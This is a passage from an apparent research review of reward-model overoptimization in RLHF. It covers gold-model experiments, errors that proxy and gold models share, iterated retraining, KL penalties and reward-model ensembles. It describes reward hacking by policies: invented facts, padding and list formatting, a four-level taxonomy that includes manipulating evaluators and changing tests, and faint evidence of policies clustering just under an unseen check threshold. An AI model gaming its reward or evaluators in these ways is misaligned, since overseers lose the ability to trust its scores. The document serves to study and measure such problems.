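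The reinforcement-learning result is weaker than it first looks. The data rule out an extra same-family effect, relative to best-of-n, only if it is larger than about 13 points. The average unmatched share in the best-of-n runs at 4 nats was about 31%, so an effect large enough to matter could have gone undetected there. The runs also used only one proxy per family, although the team repeated the training with three seeds.

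That average also does not show the large difference between the two proxies. At 4 nats, the Qwen policy had an unmatched share of 14% against the Qwen proxy and −14% against the Llama proxy (a negative share means the gold score rose more than the proxy score). For the Llama policy, the shares were 45% and 17%. The Qwen proxy was worse by 28 percentage points for both policies, even though the two proxies were matched for accuracy. This difference cancels in the comparison between same-family and cross-family pairs. By the end of training, the two proxies had almost equal unmatched shares.

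The Qwen and Llama proxies produced different faults in the policies, however. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 invented studies, laws, novels and other things, which an honest model would say it could not verify. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details 97 to 100% of the time. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so only 17 to 30% of the time, but they left 67% (Qwen policy) or 98% (Llama policy) of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

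Both proxies learned from labels made by the same gold models, so identical labels don't guarantee identical blind spots. The gold models also scored the initial policies' invented answers 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below honest admissions of uncertainty, even though one gold model is from the same family as the Qwen proxy. This is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter gold model doesn't share every blind spot of a small model in its family. But the team could test only for errors they had thought of, so they would miss any blind spot they shared with both models.

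### What the family test leaves open

The experiment varies whether the policy and the proxy are related, but the shared-error model concerns the proxy and the gold model, and the team never varied their relationship as a design factor. The two gold models share families with two of the three proxies and come from the same series, so they could miss the same errors.

Some of the team's checks come close to the missing comparison. Each proxy's correlations with the two gold models differed by at most 0.03, so the Qwen proxy did not agree with the Qwen gold model much more closely than with the Llama one. The Qwen gold model scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama gold model did, and the Llama gold model showed no preference for Llama responses. The small differences are reassuring, but the checks used the initial policies' ordinary responses, and every proxy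 learned from the average of the two gold models. The checks are therefore weak evidence about errors that become common only under optimization.

One could test this directly by training proxies from several families on one gold model's labels, optimizing policies against them, and scoring the results with that gold model and with others from different families trained on different preference data. If a proxy's gain were larger under a gold model from its own family than under the others, after correcting for how high each gold model tends to score, the proxy and that gold model would share errors. The variance in the T5 experiment suggests that closely related models do share errors, but it is unknown whether this matters between a 1-billion-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model.

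### Ways to detect a shared error

An inaccurate judge can still expose an error that the proxy and gold model share. In the model above, suppose the judge's score is t plus an error unrelated to the proxy's. However large that error is, the judge's score rises by 0.5 per unit of proxy gain, the same as the truth. A noisier judge only requires more comparisons. If the judge shares half the variance of s, its score rises by 0.625, and the gap between that and the gold score's 0.75 is half of the gold score's overstatement. The disagreement between judge and gold model is therefore a lower bound on the overstatement, and agreement does not prove there is none.

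An outside judge's independence is hard to establish. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, even though the models come from three different companies. These figures overstate shared flaws, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that agreement alone can't distinguish independent reasoning from common training. The agreement between Wang and colleagues' Gemma judges and their gold score could therefore also reflect common training.

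On tasks with an answer key, such as arithmetic or factual questions, an experimenter can count the pairs on which both the proxy and the gold model prefer the wrong answer. Suppose the proxy misranks 20% of pairs and the gold model 10%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of pairs. A higher rate means shared error, whether from common training or difficult questions, and scoring with the gold model cannot detect it either way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly uses question-by-question results to measure the similarity between 9 judges and 39 models, which is more informative than checking that their developers differ. However, tasks with answer keys may not resemble open-ended writing, where shared taste matters most.

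**Planted errors.** An experimenter can also create a shared error of known size by adding a bonus of, say, 0.3 to the gold score of every response with some harmless feature, then using the altered scores both to label the pairs and to evaluate the policy. The original score serves as the truth. The proxy learns the bonus from the labels, the policy learns to produce the feature, and the altered score records this as a gain. The experimenter can then test whether an outside judge detects the error. If it doesn't, the judge can't be used to rule out a natural error of the same size.

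*Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces a list of 52 biases that could serve as such features. Researchers wrote them for auditing games, in which investigators look for a model's hidden objective. They include preferences for web pages with redundant tags and for database queries that request every column.

A gold model that shares the proxy's errors can be very misleading. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a policy with five possible outputs and a proxy with a planted error, which gives the rarest output, e, a score of 1.00 when its true reward is 0.10. Suppose a gold model repeats this error but scores the other four outputs correctly. Best-of-8 returns e only 4% of the time, and the gold score is 0.71 against a true reward of 0.68. Best-of-1,000 returns e 99% of the time, so the gold score is almost 1.00, the highest possible, while the true reward is 0.10, lower than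 before optimization.

Human spot checks can reveal shared blind spots because people have no pretraining in common with either model, and a modest number of comparisons can be enough. Suppose optimization raises the proxy score by one unit in the model above, with scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. The gold score predicts that the optimized policy beats the initial one in 68% of comparisons, but the true rate is 62%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 550 comparisons. They would cost about $165 at AlpacaFarm's crowdworker price, or $550 to more than $5,500 at Lambert's 2026 estimate.

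The human comparisons should use responses from the end of optimization, where a shared error is largest. Raters also need enough time to check facts, because a gold model trained on hurried human choices may have learned its errors from those choices. Crowdworkers who favor longer answers would approve of a policy that pads its answers, and a gold model trained on their choices would give that policy high scores.

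## Which results could be products of the setup?

The setup can mislead because the proxy and gold models may share errors. It also simplifies real RLHF in other ways, each of which can make overoptimization look milder or worse than it would be with human labelers.

### Gold scores on unfamiliar text

A gold model is trained on comparisons of ordinary answers, but the gold curve falls only after optimization has moved the policy away from such answers. The proxy becomes unreliable on this unfamiliar text, and the gold model can too. The decline looks too early and too steep if the gold model penalizes unusual answers that readers would accept, and it looks too late or doesn't appear if the gold model overrates unusual answers that readers would dislike.

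*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* acknowledges that its gold judge's agreement with Reddit votes on human-written stories does not show that the judge is reliable on stories a policy writes later. The study's own results give reason for concern, because the same kind of accuracy poorly predicted how well the smaller judges worked in training.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gold score and independent judges disagreed about heavily optimized answers. Training a Qwen policy on the lower of two proxies' scores, instead of on one proxy's score, raised the average final gold score from 1.67 to 1.78. But the judges preferred the trained policy to the initial one less often, in 61.4% of comparisons instead of 66.6%. Someone using only the gold score would have concluded that training on two proxies worked better, the opposite of what the judges' preferences suggested. The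 result comes from two seeds with noticeably different win rates, and it doesn't show whether the gold score or the judges were wrong.

The two Gemma judges agreed on 87.9% of 7,200 pairs that included answers from trained policies, compared with 89% of ordinary reference pairs. Their verdicts on the optimized answers were therefore not random, but two judges from the same family can make the same mistakes.

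Human raters in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 study and crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm also saw the decline, so it is not a product of the gold model. The human evidence does not confirm exactly where the gold curve turns or how steeply it falls, which α and β describe. Gao and colleagues note that under their formulas the loss becomes unbounded in the limit of optimization, but a learned gold model is least trustworthy there.

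### A target that a network can learn

A gold model gives each answer one number, so its preferences never form a cycle, but the majority preferences of a group of people can. Suppose three labelers rank answers A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores reproduces this pattern. A Bradley–Terry model minimizes its loss by giving all three answers the same score, which leaves a loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model that correctly predicted the two-thirds majorities would have a loss of 0.637. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels can close that gap as long as the model outputs one score per answer.

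A large enough proxy trained on a gold model's hard labels can in principle bring the loss close to zero, so the setup may exaggerate how much larger proxies and more labels help. In their theory, Aouad and colleagues explicitly assume that every response has a single gold reward, and label noise averages out with enough comparisons. If people disagree systematically, more labels converge on the average preference of the group, which may not be what a particular user wants.

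A gold model much larger than the proxy is harder to learn, but even a 70-billion-parameter gold model is a fixed function that gives one score per answer.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit of size is real. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human labels and still found larger models less prone to overoptimization, although each model served as both policy and reward model. A cleaner test would train the same range of proxy sizes twice on the same pairs, once with human labels and once with gold labels, and compare how fast held-out accuracy grows with size. The 10,000 AlpacaFarm pairs already have human labels and would be enough for a small version.

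### A proxy trained only once

Standard experiments train the proxy reward model once and then optimize against it for as long as the researcher chooses. In practice, developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. A single-round experiment may therefore overstate how badly their policies will overoptimize.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes the gain for a distance of d/k:

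$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score in a single round peaks at 0.90 when d is about 4.5. Four rounds over the same total distance would reach 2.14.

Setting the formula's derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = k·e^(α/β − 1), so k rounds multiply both the peak's distance and its height by k. In the example, four rounds would give a peak of 3.6 at a KL divergence of about 320 nats. A fourfold gain from retraining the proxy three times is hard to believe, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when k is too large or the distance per round too short. They also noted that retraining does not reduce the part of the error that α captures, such as the effect of noise.

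Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the team trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most configurations used eight random seeds. The team compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

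| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all data together | All data together worked best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Proxy | Latest only, or a combination of the proxies from every round | Similar with 70-million-parameter proxies; combinations improved with larger ones |
| Starting policy | The initial policy, the previous round's policy, or a mixture | The initial policy was the most robust |

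In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, however the team combined the data, as long as each round started from the initial policy. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The flattening is compatible with the predicted log k, since a second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. But the experiment does not directly test the formula, which describes a policy that moves a short distance in each round and continues from where it stopped. When the team continued from the previous policy, the results were the worst of all, and the average gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, each round ran for a full 6,000 steps, so the policy had already overoptimized before training on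 the new proxy began. The experiment shows that retraining does not reliably fix a policy that has already overoptimized, but it does not show whether short rounds would do as well as the formula predicts.

Part of the improvement may also come from the amount of data. The first proxy learned from only 1,000 comparisons, and the 2022 proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000. The proxy trained on all the data had 4,000 by the end. But the amount of data can't explain the whole improvement, because proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one. New comparisons of the current policy's answers seem to improve a proxy more than the same number of comparisons of the initial policy's answers.

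Retraining the proxy may look more effective in a synthetic experiment than it would be in practice, because the gold model both corrects the proxy and scores the result. Each round moves the proxy closer to the gold model, including its errors. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The gold score cannot show this if the gold model has the same blind spots.

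### Collapse or plateau

Whether the gold score collapses or levels off depends partly on the KL penalty:

| Experiment | Weight of the KL penalty | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, most runs | 0 | Falls |
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, first round | 0.0001 | Falls below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Wang and colleagues, one exploratory run | 0.001 | 0.067 standard deviations below its peak |
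| Wang and colleagues, main runs | 0.005 | Levels off |
| Wang and colleagues, one seed per setting | 0.01 and 0.05 | At most 0.007 below its peak |
| Coste and colleagues, single proxy, noisy labels | 0.2 | No overoptimization, but a lower final score |

Penalty weights cannot be compared between studies, because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the proxy's scores. Within Wang and colleagues' study, where the scale is fixed, a weaker penalty goes with a larger fall in gold reward. An experiment without a penalty may therefore show a steeper collapse than a developer who uses one would see.

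The evidence for this is weak because the runs with weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 each used only one seed. Wang and colleagues' losses ranged from 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations overall, so a single loss of 0.067 suggests a trend but doesn't establish it. That loss is also small compared with the total gain in gold score, which was well over one standard deviation in the main Qwen runs.

Subtracting the final score from the highest checkpoint score can also produce a fall when the true curve is flat, because the highest of many noisy checkpoints is usually high partly by chance. In simulations with no true loss, Wang and colleagues measured an average fall of 0.09 this way. When they smoothed the curve over three checkpoints at a time and subtracted the average of the last three instead of the final score, the false fall shrank to 0.02. Some small declines in other studies could be artifacts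 of this kind, but the large ones, such as a drop below zero, could not.

The KL penalty may not fully explain Wang and colleagues' plateau, because some of their policies drifted past the KL divergence at which the first-round policies in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* collapsed (assuming that the two studies estimate KL divergence in comparable ways). Better proxies may explain part of the plateau. Wang and colleagues' proxies had at least a billion parameters and 3,000 or more training pairs, compared with 70 million parameters and 1,000 pairs in the first-round experiment.

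Overoptimization can persist after the gold score plateaus. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising, so nearly all the later proxy gain had no matching gold gain. A developer watching only the proxy would have kept training for no benefit.

### Choosing settings by gold score

A developer who trains on human labels cannot see where the gold score peaks. Reporting the peak score therefore assumes a stopping rule that the developer doesn't have, and it favors methods whose scores rise high and then fall sharply.

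*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares two judges whose ranking depends on whether their policies are measured at their peaks or at the end of training. The experimenters trained one policy with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had learned from gold labels, and another with the same judge before that training. The trained judge's policy had the higher peak, at 803 gold Elo points, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the untrained judge's policy was at 542. The study reports both peak ratings and the average of each policy's five best checkpoints. The average is less sensitive to a single lucky checkpoint, but the five are still chosen using the gold judge.

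Hyperparameter tuning can leak information from the gold model in the same way. If a researcher tries ten strengths of a new penalty, keeps the one with the highest gold score, and compares it with a baseline at its default setting, the new method has had ten chances to fit the gold model and the baseline only one. Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes the luck of picking the highest of several noisy scores, but the new method still has the advantage of having been tuned on gold scores for optimized policies, which a developer could get only by paying people to judge the policies' outputs.

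Tuning on held-out preference labels is fairer, because a developer can also set aside some human comparisons. Aouad and colleagues chose their proxies' learning rate this way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used the same 1,000 pairs to compare training methods for the judges and to supply prompts for evaluating the policies. No model was trained on these pairs, so the leak is probably small, but separate prompts would have avoided it.

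When gold scores enter the training reward, their average is no longer a neutral measure. For experiments in which the gold model checked some of the policy's answers during training, Wang and colleagues switched their main outcome to the win rate that the Gemma judges gave the final policy on 300 prompts. They still used gold scores in short pilot runs to set the size of the penalty for answers that failed the check. They also fixed their metrics before each experiment and logged later changes, so readers can more easily see which choices came after the results.

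### Small models, few seeds and default settings

Most of these experiments use policies with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, largely because larger models need more compute. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, one seed of one configuration took about 35 hours on an A100 and another 18 hours to score with the gold model, so eight seeds took about 420 hours. Wang and colleagues used 1,276 A100 hours for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and left larger models to labs with more resources.

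Using small models could make overoptimization look either milder or more severe. A small policy may be worse at finding the proxy's errors, but a small proxy has more errors to find. If larger policies exploit the proxy sooner, as the story-writing experiment suggests, experiments with small policies may overestimate the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks.

Averages over a few seeds can also hide different kinds of outcome. When Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi started each round from a mixture of earlier policies, the average gold score improved steadily, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. A study with three seeds might include no such failures and so report that a method is safe.

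Gao and colleagues suspected that two of their results were artifacts of the setup. One was that the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons was roughly the same for every proxy size, and the other was that the KL penalty acts only like early stopping. Aouad and colleagues found no such threshold, which supports the first suspicion. The second suspicion is harder to dismiss because most of the 2022 PPO settings were defaults. PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of KL divergence only if the implementation is well tuned, so other settings could change how much KL divergence reinforcement learning needs compared with best-of-n.

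"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports "visually similar results" with WebGPT, which is its main evidence that the results are not specific to one environment. This makes it less likely that the InstructGPT prompts alone produced the curves. It is weak evidence for the formulas, because the WebGPT results appear only in a footnote without fitted coefficients, and both environments come from the same company.

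Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that behavior in small testbeds also appears in larger models. In their experiments, headings, lists and other formatting accounted for 35% of the false gain when a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen proxy. They also examined three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose developers had released versions from before and after preference training. The share of answers with such formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. The behavior is therefore not unique to the testbed, though this does not show that the extra formatting made the answers worse.

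### Policies too weak to manipulate the proxy

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may break down for policies able to manipulate the proxy, and that warning still applies. Testbeds in 2026 also use small policies, so their curves may underestimate the risk from stronger ones. A policy that finds an effective way to manipulate its evaluator could produce a sudden jump in proxy score, unlike the smooth curves the formulas describe.

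*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts ways of exploiting a reward into four levels:

- Feature-level: amplifying surface traits that tend to score well, such as length or politeness.
- Representation-level: reaching an accepted answer by a shortcut, for example with invented reasoning.
- Evaluator-level: exploiting the biases of the particular model that gives the score.
- Environment-level: changing the tests, logs or tools that produce the score.

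Gold-model experiments mostly show surface traits and invented details. They rule out environment-level exploitation almost by design, because the policy writes a single answer and cannot access the code that scores it.

Wang and colleagues looked for text addressed to the grader, a simple form of evaluator manipulation. Their automatic rule found no genuine case in 46,500 outputs. This is useful evidence about models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, but we can infer little from it about larger ones. The rule would also miss tactics subtler than explicit appeals to the grader.

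The experiments showed a faint sign that a policy can adapt to a rule it never sees. In some runs, the gold model checked only answers on which two proxies disagreed by more than a fixed threshold, and a checked answer lost reward if its proxy score was too far above its gold score. In these runs, the number of answers just below the disagreement threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% when the checks were random. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The policy did not avoid the checks overall, since the share of checked answers rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern without any intent by the policy, because answers just under the threshold kept their full reward.

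A stronger policy could also mislead the gold model. If it learned to write convincing wrong answers that both the proxy and gold models score highly, the gold score would keep rising and the experiment would record this as an improvement.

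## Do reward model ensembles prevent overoptimization?

Ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not reliably prevent it. An ensemble combines the scores of several proxy reward models into one reward, in the hope that when one proxy overrates a response, the others will give it ordinary scores. The evidence for ensembles has weakened as researchers have used evaluators less closely related to the proxies. In 2023, a synthetic experiment found that two kinds of ensemble nearly eliminated overoptimization. Later that year, a study with human labels found that ensembles only reduced it. In an October 2026 experiment, independent judges rated policies trained on a two-proxy ensemble worse than policies trained on a single proxy.

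### Rules for combining scores

Suppose an ensemble has k proxies and R_i is the score that proxy i gives a response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The mean gives every proxy's score equal weight. The minimum, also known as worst-case optimization, uses only the lowest score. The variance penalty, or uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, where λ is a constant. The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative because they lower the reward of a response when the proxies' scores for it differ widely.

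The table applies the rules to four answers to the earlier question about bread in the fridge, with invented scores and λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Gold score | Scores of the five members | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B: repeats the question five times | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 4.9 | 1.10 | 0.0 | −0.71 |
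| C: long list that wrongly blames dry air | 0.1 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.60 | 1.4 | 1.59 |
| D: fuller and correct | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.5 | 1.22 |

The fifth member overrates B so much, at 4.9, that B beats A under the mean, although the other four members score B near zero. Both conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, rank A above B. But the minimum also ranks A above D because one member underrates D, while the mean and the variance penalty rank D higher, as the gold model does. All five members overrate C, and C ranks first under every rule.

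The minimum also needs scores with a common zero point. A proxy trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. If one member's scores for a prompt were all 5 points lower, that member would always supply the minimum, and the other four would have no influence. The constants do not affect which response has the highest mean. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the constants by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to DPO, where each member is a policy with an implied reward. It fixes the zero point by subtracting each member's average implied reward over part of the data for the same prompt.

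The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that works for one set of proxies may be too strong or too weak for another. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

### Results with a gold model

In their open testbed, Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data and changed only the random seed, which determined the initial values of the proxy's output layer and the order of the training pairs. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters.

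Under best-of-n sampling with n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were noiseless, and up to about 75% higher when 25% of the labels were flipped. The gold score did not fall under either conservative rule, but it fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged and the labels were noisy.

These percentages make the underlying differences look larger than they are, because a gold score has no natural zero and a percentage gain depends on where the zero is. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison from the same experiment, with noisy labels, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single proxy's choice on about 58% of prompts, and the three rules were within half a percentage point of one another. So the mean ended up about as good as the conservative rules, even though it overoptimized.

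The choice of rule mattered more for PPO. With noisy labels and 7-million-parameter proxies, policies trained on the mean beat single-proxy policies on 50.8% of prompts, barely better than chance. Policies trained on the minimum won on 57.9%, and those trained with the variance penalty won on 59.0%.

The conservative rules alone did not eliminate overoptimization under PPO. Coste and colleagues also had to add a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not notably affect the final gold score. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final gold score. The team chose each method's weight using final gold scores, which a developer with only human labels could not do.

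With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This supports the intended explanation that a policy trained on the mean moves toward responses that some members overrate, and that the penalty discourages this. Ensembles of four and five members performed similarly, and both did better than three. The benefits also held with 35% of labels flipped and in runs of 10,000 PPO steps.

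### Results with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their proxies on human labels for three tasks: Reddit summaries, assistant dialogues, and one-sentence news summaries that had to be consistent with the article. For the news task, the reward came from models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The proxies had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

The team built two kinds of five-member ensemble from the 25 reward models per size described earlier. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues used, all members start from the same pretrained model, while in a pretraining ensemble each member starts from a different one.

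The main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same human labels. It predicted 79.5% of held-out labels for the Reddit summaries, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter proxies. It resembled a gold model, except that it did not label the proxies' training data. The table shows how often this evaluator scored the selected response above one from the initial policy when the ensembles used the mean:

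| Task | Proxy size | Single proxy | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogues, best-of-32 | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning ensembles added 1 to 3 percentage points, and pretraining ensembles added 2 to 6. Pretraining ensembles do better because their members are more diverse. At the largest size, two reward models with different pretraining picked the same best-of-64 summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

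A larger proxy can be as good as an ensemble. For the Reddit summaries, one 3-billion-parameter proxy won 85.3% of comparisons, about the same as an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter proxies, which have 3.9 billion parameters in total. Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble still helps when the proxies are large, so developers can combine the two approaches. But pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning take less compute but help less.

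The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did slightly worse except with the smaller proxies on summaries. This differs from the results of Coste and colleagues, perhaps because best-of-64 applies only about 3.2 nats of optimization, compared with 8.4 for best-of-12,500. With fewer draws, the policy is less likely to produce a response that one ensemble member scores far too high.

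Reinforcement learning went much further from the initial policy, and overoptimization returned. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average score for the Reddit summaries, again with the mean. A lower KL penalty weight lets the policy move further:

| Proxy size | Reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.03 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | Single proxy | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| | Fine-tuning ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
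| | Pretraining ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770M | Single proxy | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| | Fine-tuning ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| | Pretraining ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3B | Single proxy | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| | Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| | Pretraining ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

At the smallest size, even the pretraining ensemble's score fell when the penalty was weakest. At 770 million parameters, the single proxy and the fine-tuning ensemble declined slightly at the end, while the pretraining ensemble kept improving. At 3 billion parameters, none of them declined according to this evaluator, although PaLM 2's judgments did show a decline.

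### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for behaviors that policies developed during reinforcement learning. In the dialogue task, policies trained against the ensemble came to write about half of their answers as lists, as did policies trained against three of its five members. Only about 8% of the human-labeled responses were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred responses than the rejected ones. In the Reddit task, summaries from policies trained against the ensemble doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. The labels only slightly favored longer summaries and copying.

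The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The team suspects that ensembles helped little on this task because every model could find the same simple strategy of writing a short summary.

Combining the members did not help because they all rewarded these habits. The team argues that ensemble members disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from that data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward these distant responses.

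### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement follows from how errors combine. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider k evaluators whose errors each have variance σ² and whose average correlation with one another is ρ. The error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

With five members and independent errors, the variance of the ensemble's average error is 0.2σ². If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding members cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². That remaining variance comes from the shared error s in the model described earlier.

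Afrin and Shihab then bound how much the mean proxy score overstates the quality of the highest-scoring of n responses. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement is at most the standard deviation of the mean's error times √(2 log n). For n = 12,500, the bound is 4.3σ for a single proxy, where σ is the standard deviation of each proxy's error. With a correlation of 0.5 between the proxies' errors, averaging five proxies lowers the bound by less than a quarter, to 3.4σ, and averaging infinitely many lowers it to 3.1σ.

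The conservative rules cannot detect a shared error either. If a response's true quality were one point lower and every member's error for it were one point higher, every score would stay the same, and so would the mean, the minimum and the variance. Any rule that uses only the members' scores would therefore treat the two cases identically. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or an answer key.

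A gold model can provide evidence that an ensemble prevents a policy from exploiting reward errors, but only errors that the gold model does not share. In Coste et al.'s experiment, the ensemble members differed only in their random seeds, so the ensemble could correct errors caused by those differences, and the gold model could measure the improvement. Exploiting an error that the gold model shared with all five proxies would instead have raised the gold score.

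Lists and length are plausible examples, because that gold model was trained on the preferences of AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, who favored longer answers and answers with lists. A policy that drifted toward lists, as the policies in the human-label study did, might have scored higher on the gold model. Coste and colleagues measured all their gains with the gold model, so their results cannot settle this.

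Coste and colleagues describe the conservative methods' samples as strong, but the answers about the airport closest to Seattle give some cause for doubt because they contain invented facts. The PPO policy trained on the ensemble minimum put the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles east of the city. It is actually about 13 miles south of downtown. Both policies named the right airport and avoided the worst of the single-proxy policy's repetition, so the ensembles did fix an obvious fault.

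The evaluator does not fully explain why the studies disagree. Even scores from the larger T5 model, which was trained on the same labels as the proxies, showed overoptimization with fine-tuning ensembles. The studies also used different tasks, policies and lengths of training, so comparing them cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the evaluator. An outside judge could score the policies of Coste and colleagues to test how much their result depends on the gold model.

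### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* built ensembles from the proxies of successive training rounds, so the members had learned from different preference data. It tested the mean and minimum of the proxies' rewards, and also averaging the proxies' parameters, which requires running only one model. The combinations did about as well as the latest proxy alone when the proxies had 70 million parameters, and improved with larger proxies. The gold model was the one that Coste and colleagues used.

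Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems with known solutions, and five automatic judges from three model families scored the answers. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. The judge that had performed best on separate problems selected a right answer for 9 of those 44, and the mean score of all five judges selected one for 12. No other selection rule did significantly better than the mean, and the best selected a right answer for 13.

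On average, the five-judge ensemble selected a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), but it still missed most of the right answers. The model solved about 3% of the problems per attempt, so these counts are too small to rank the rules. Best-of-32 also applies little optimization pressure.

Wang and colleagues tested the minimum under reinforcement learning in October 2026. They trained a Qwen policy on the lower score of two proxies from different model families, which should make more diverse errors than two copies of one model. Part of the result appeared earlier as an example of the gold score and the judges disagreeing. The full comparison is:

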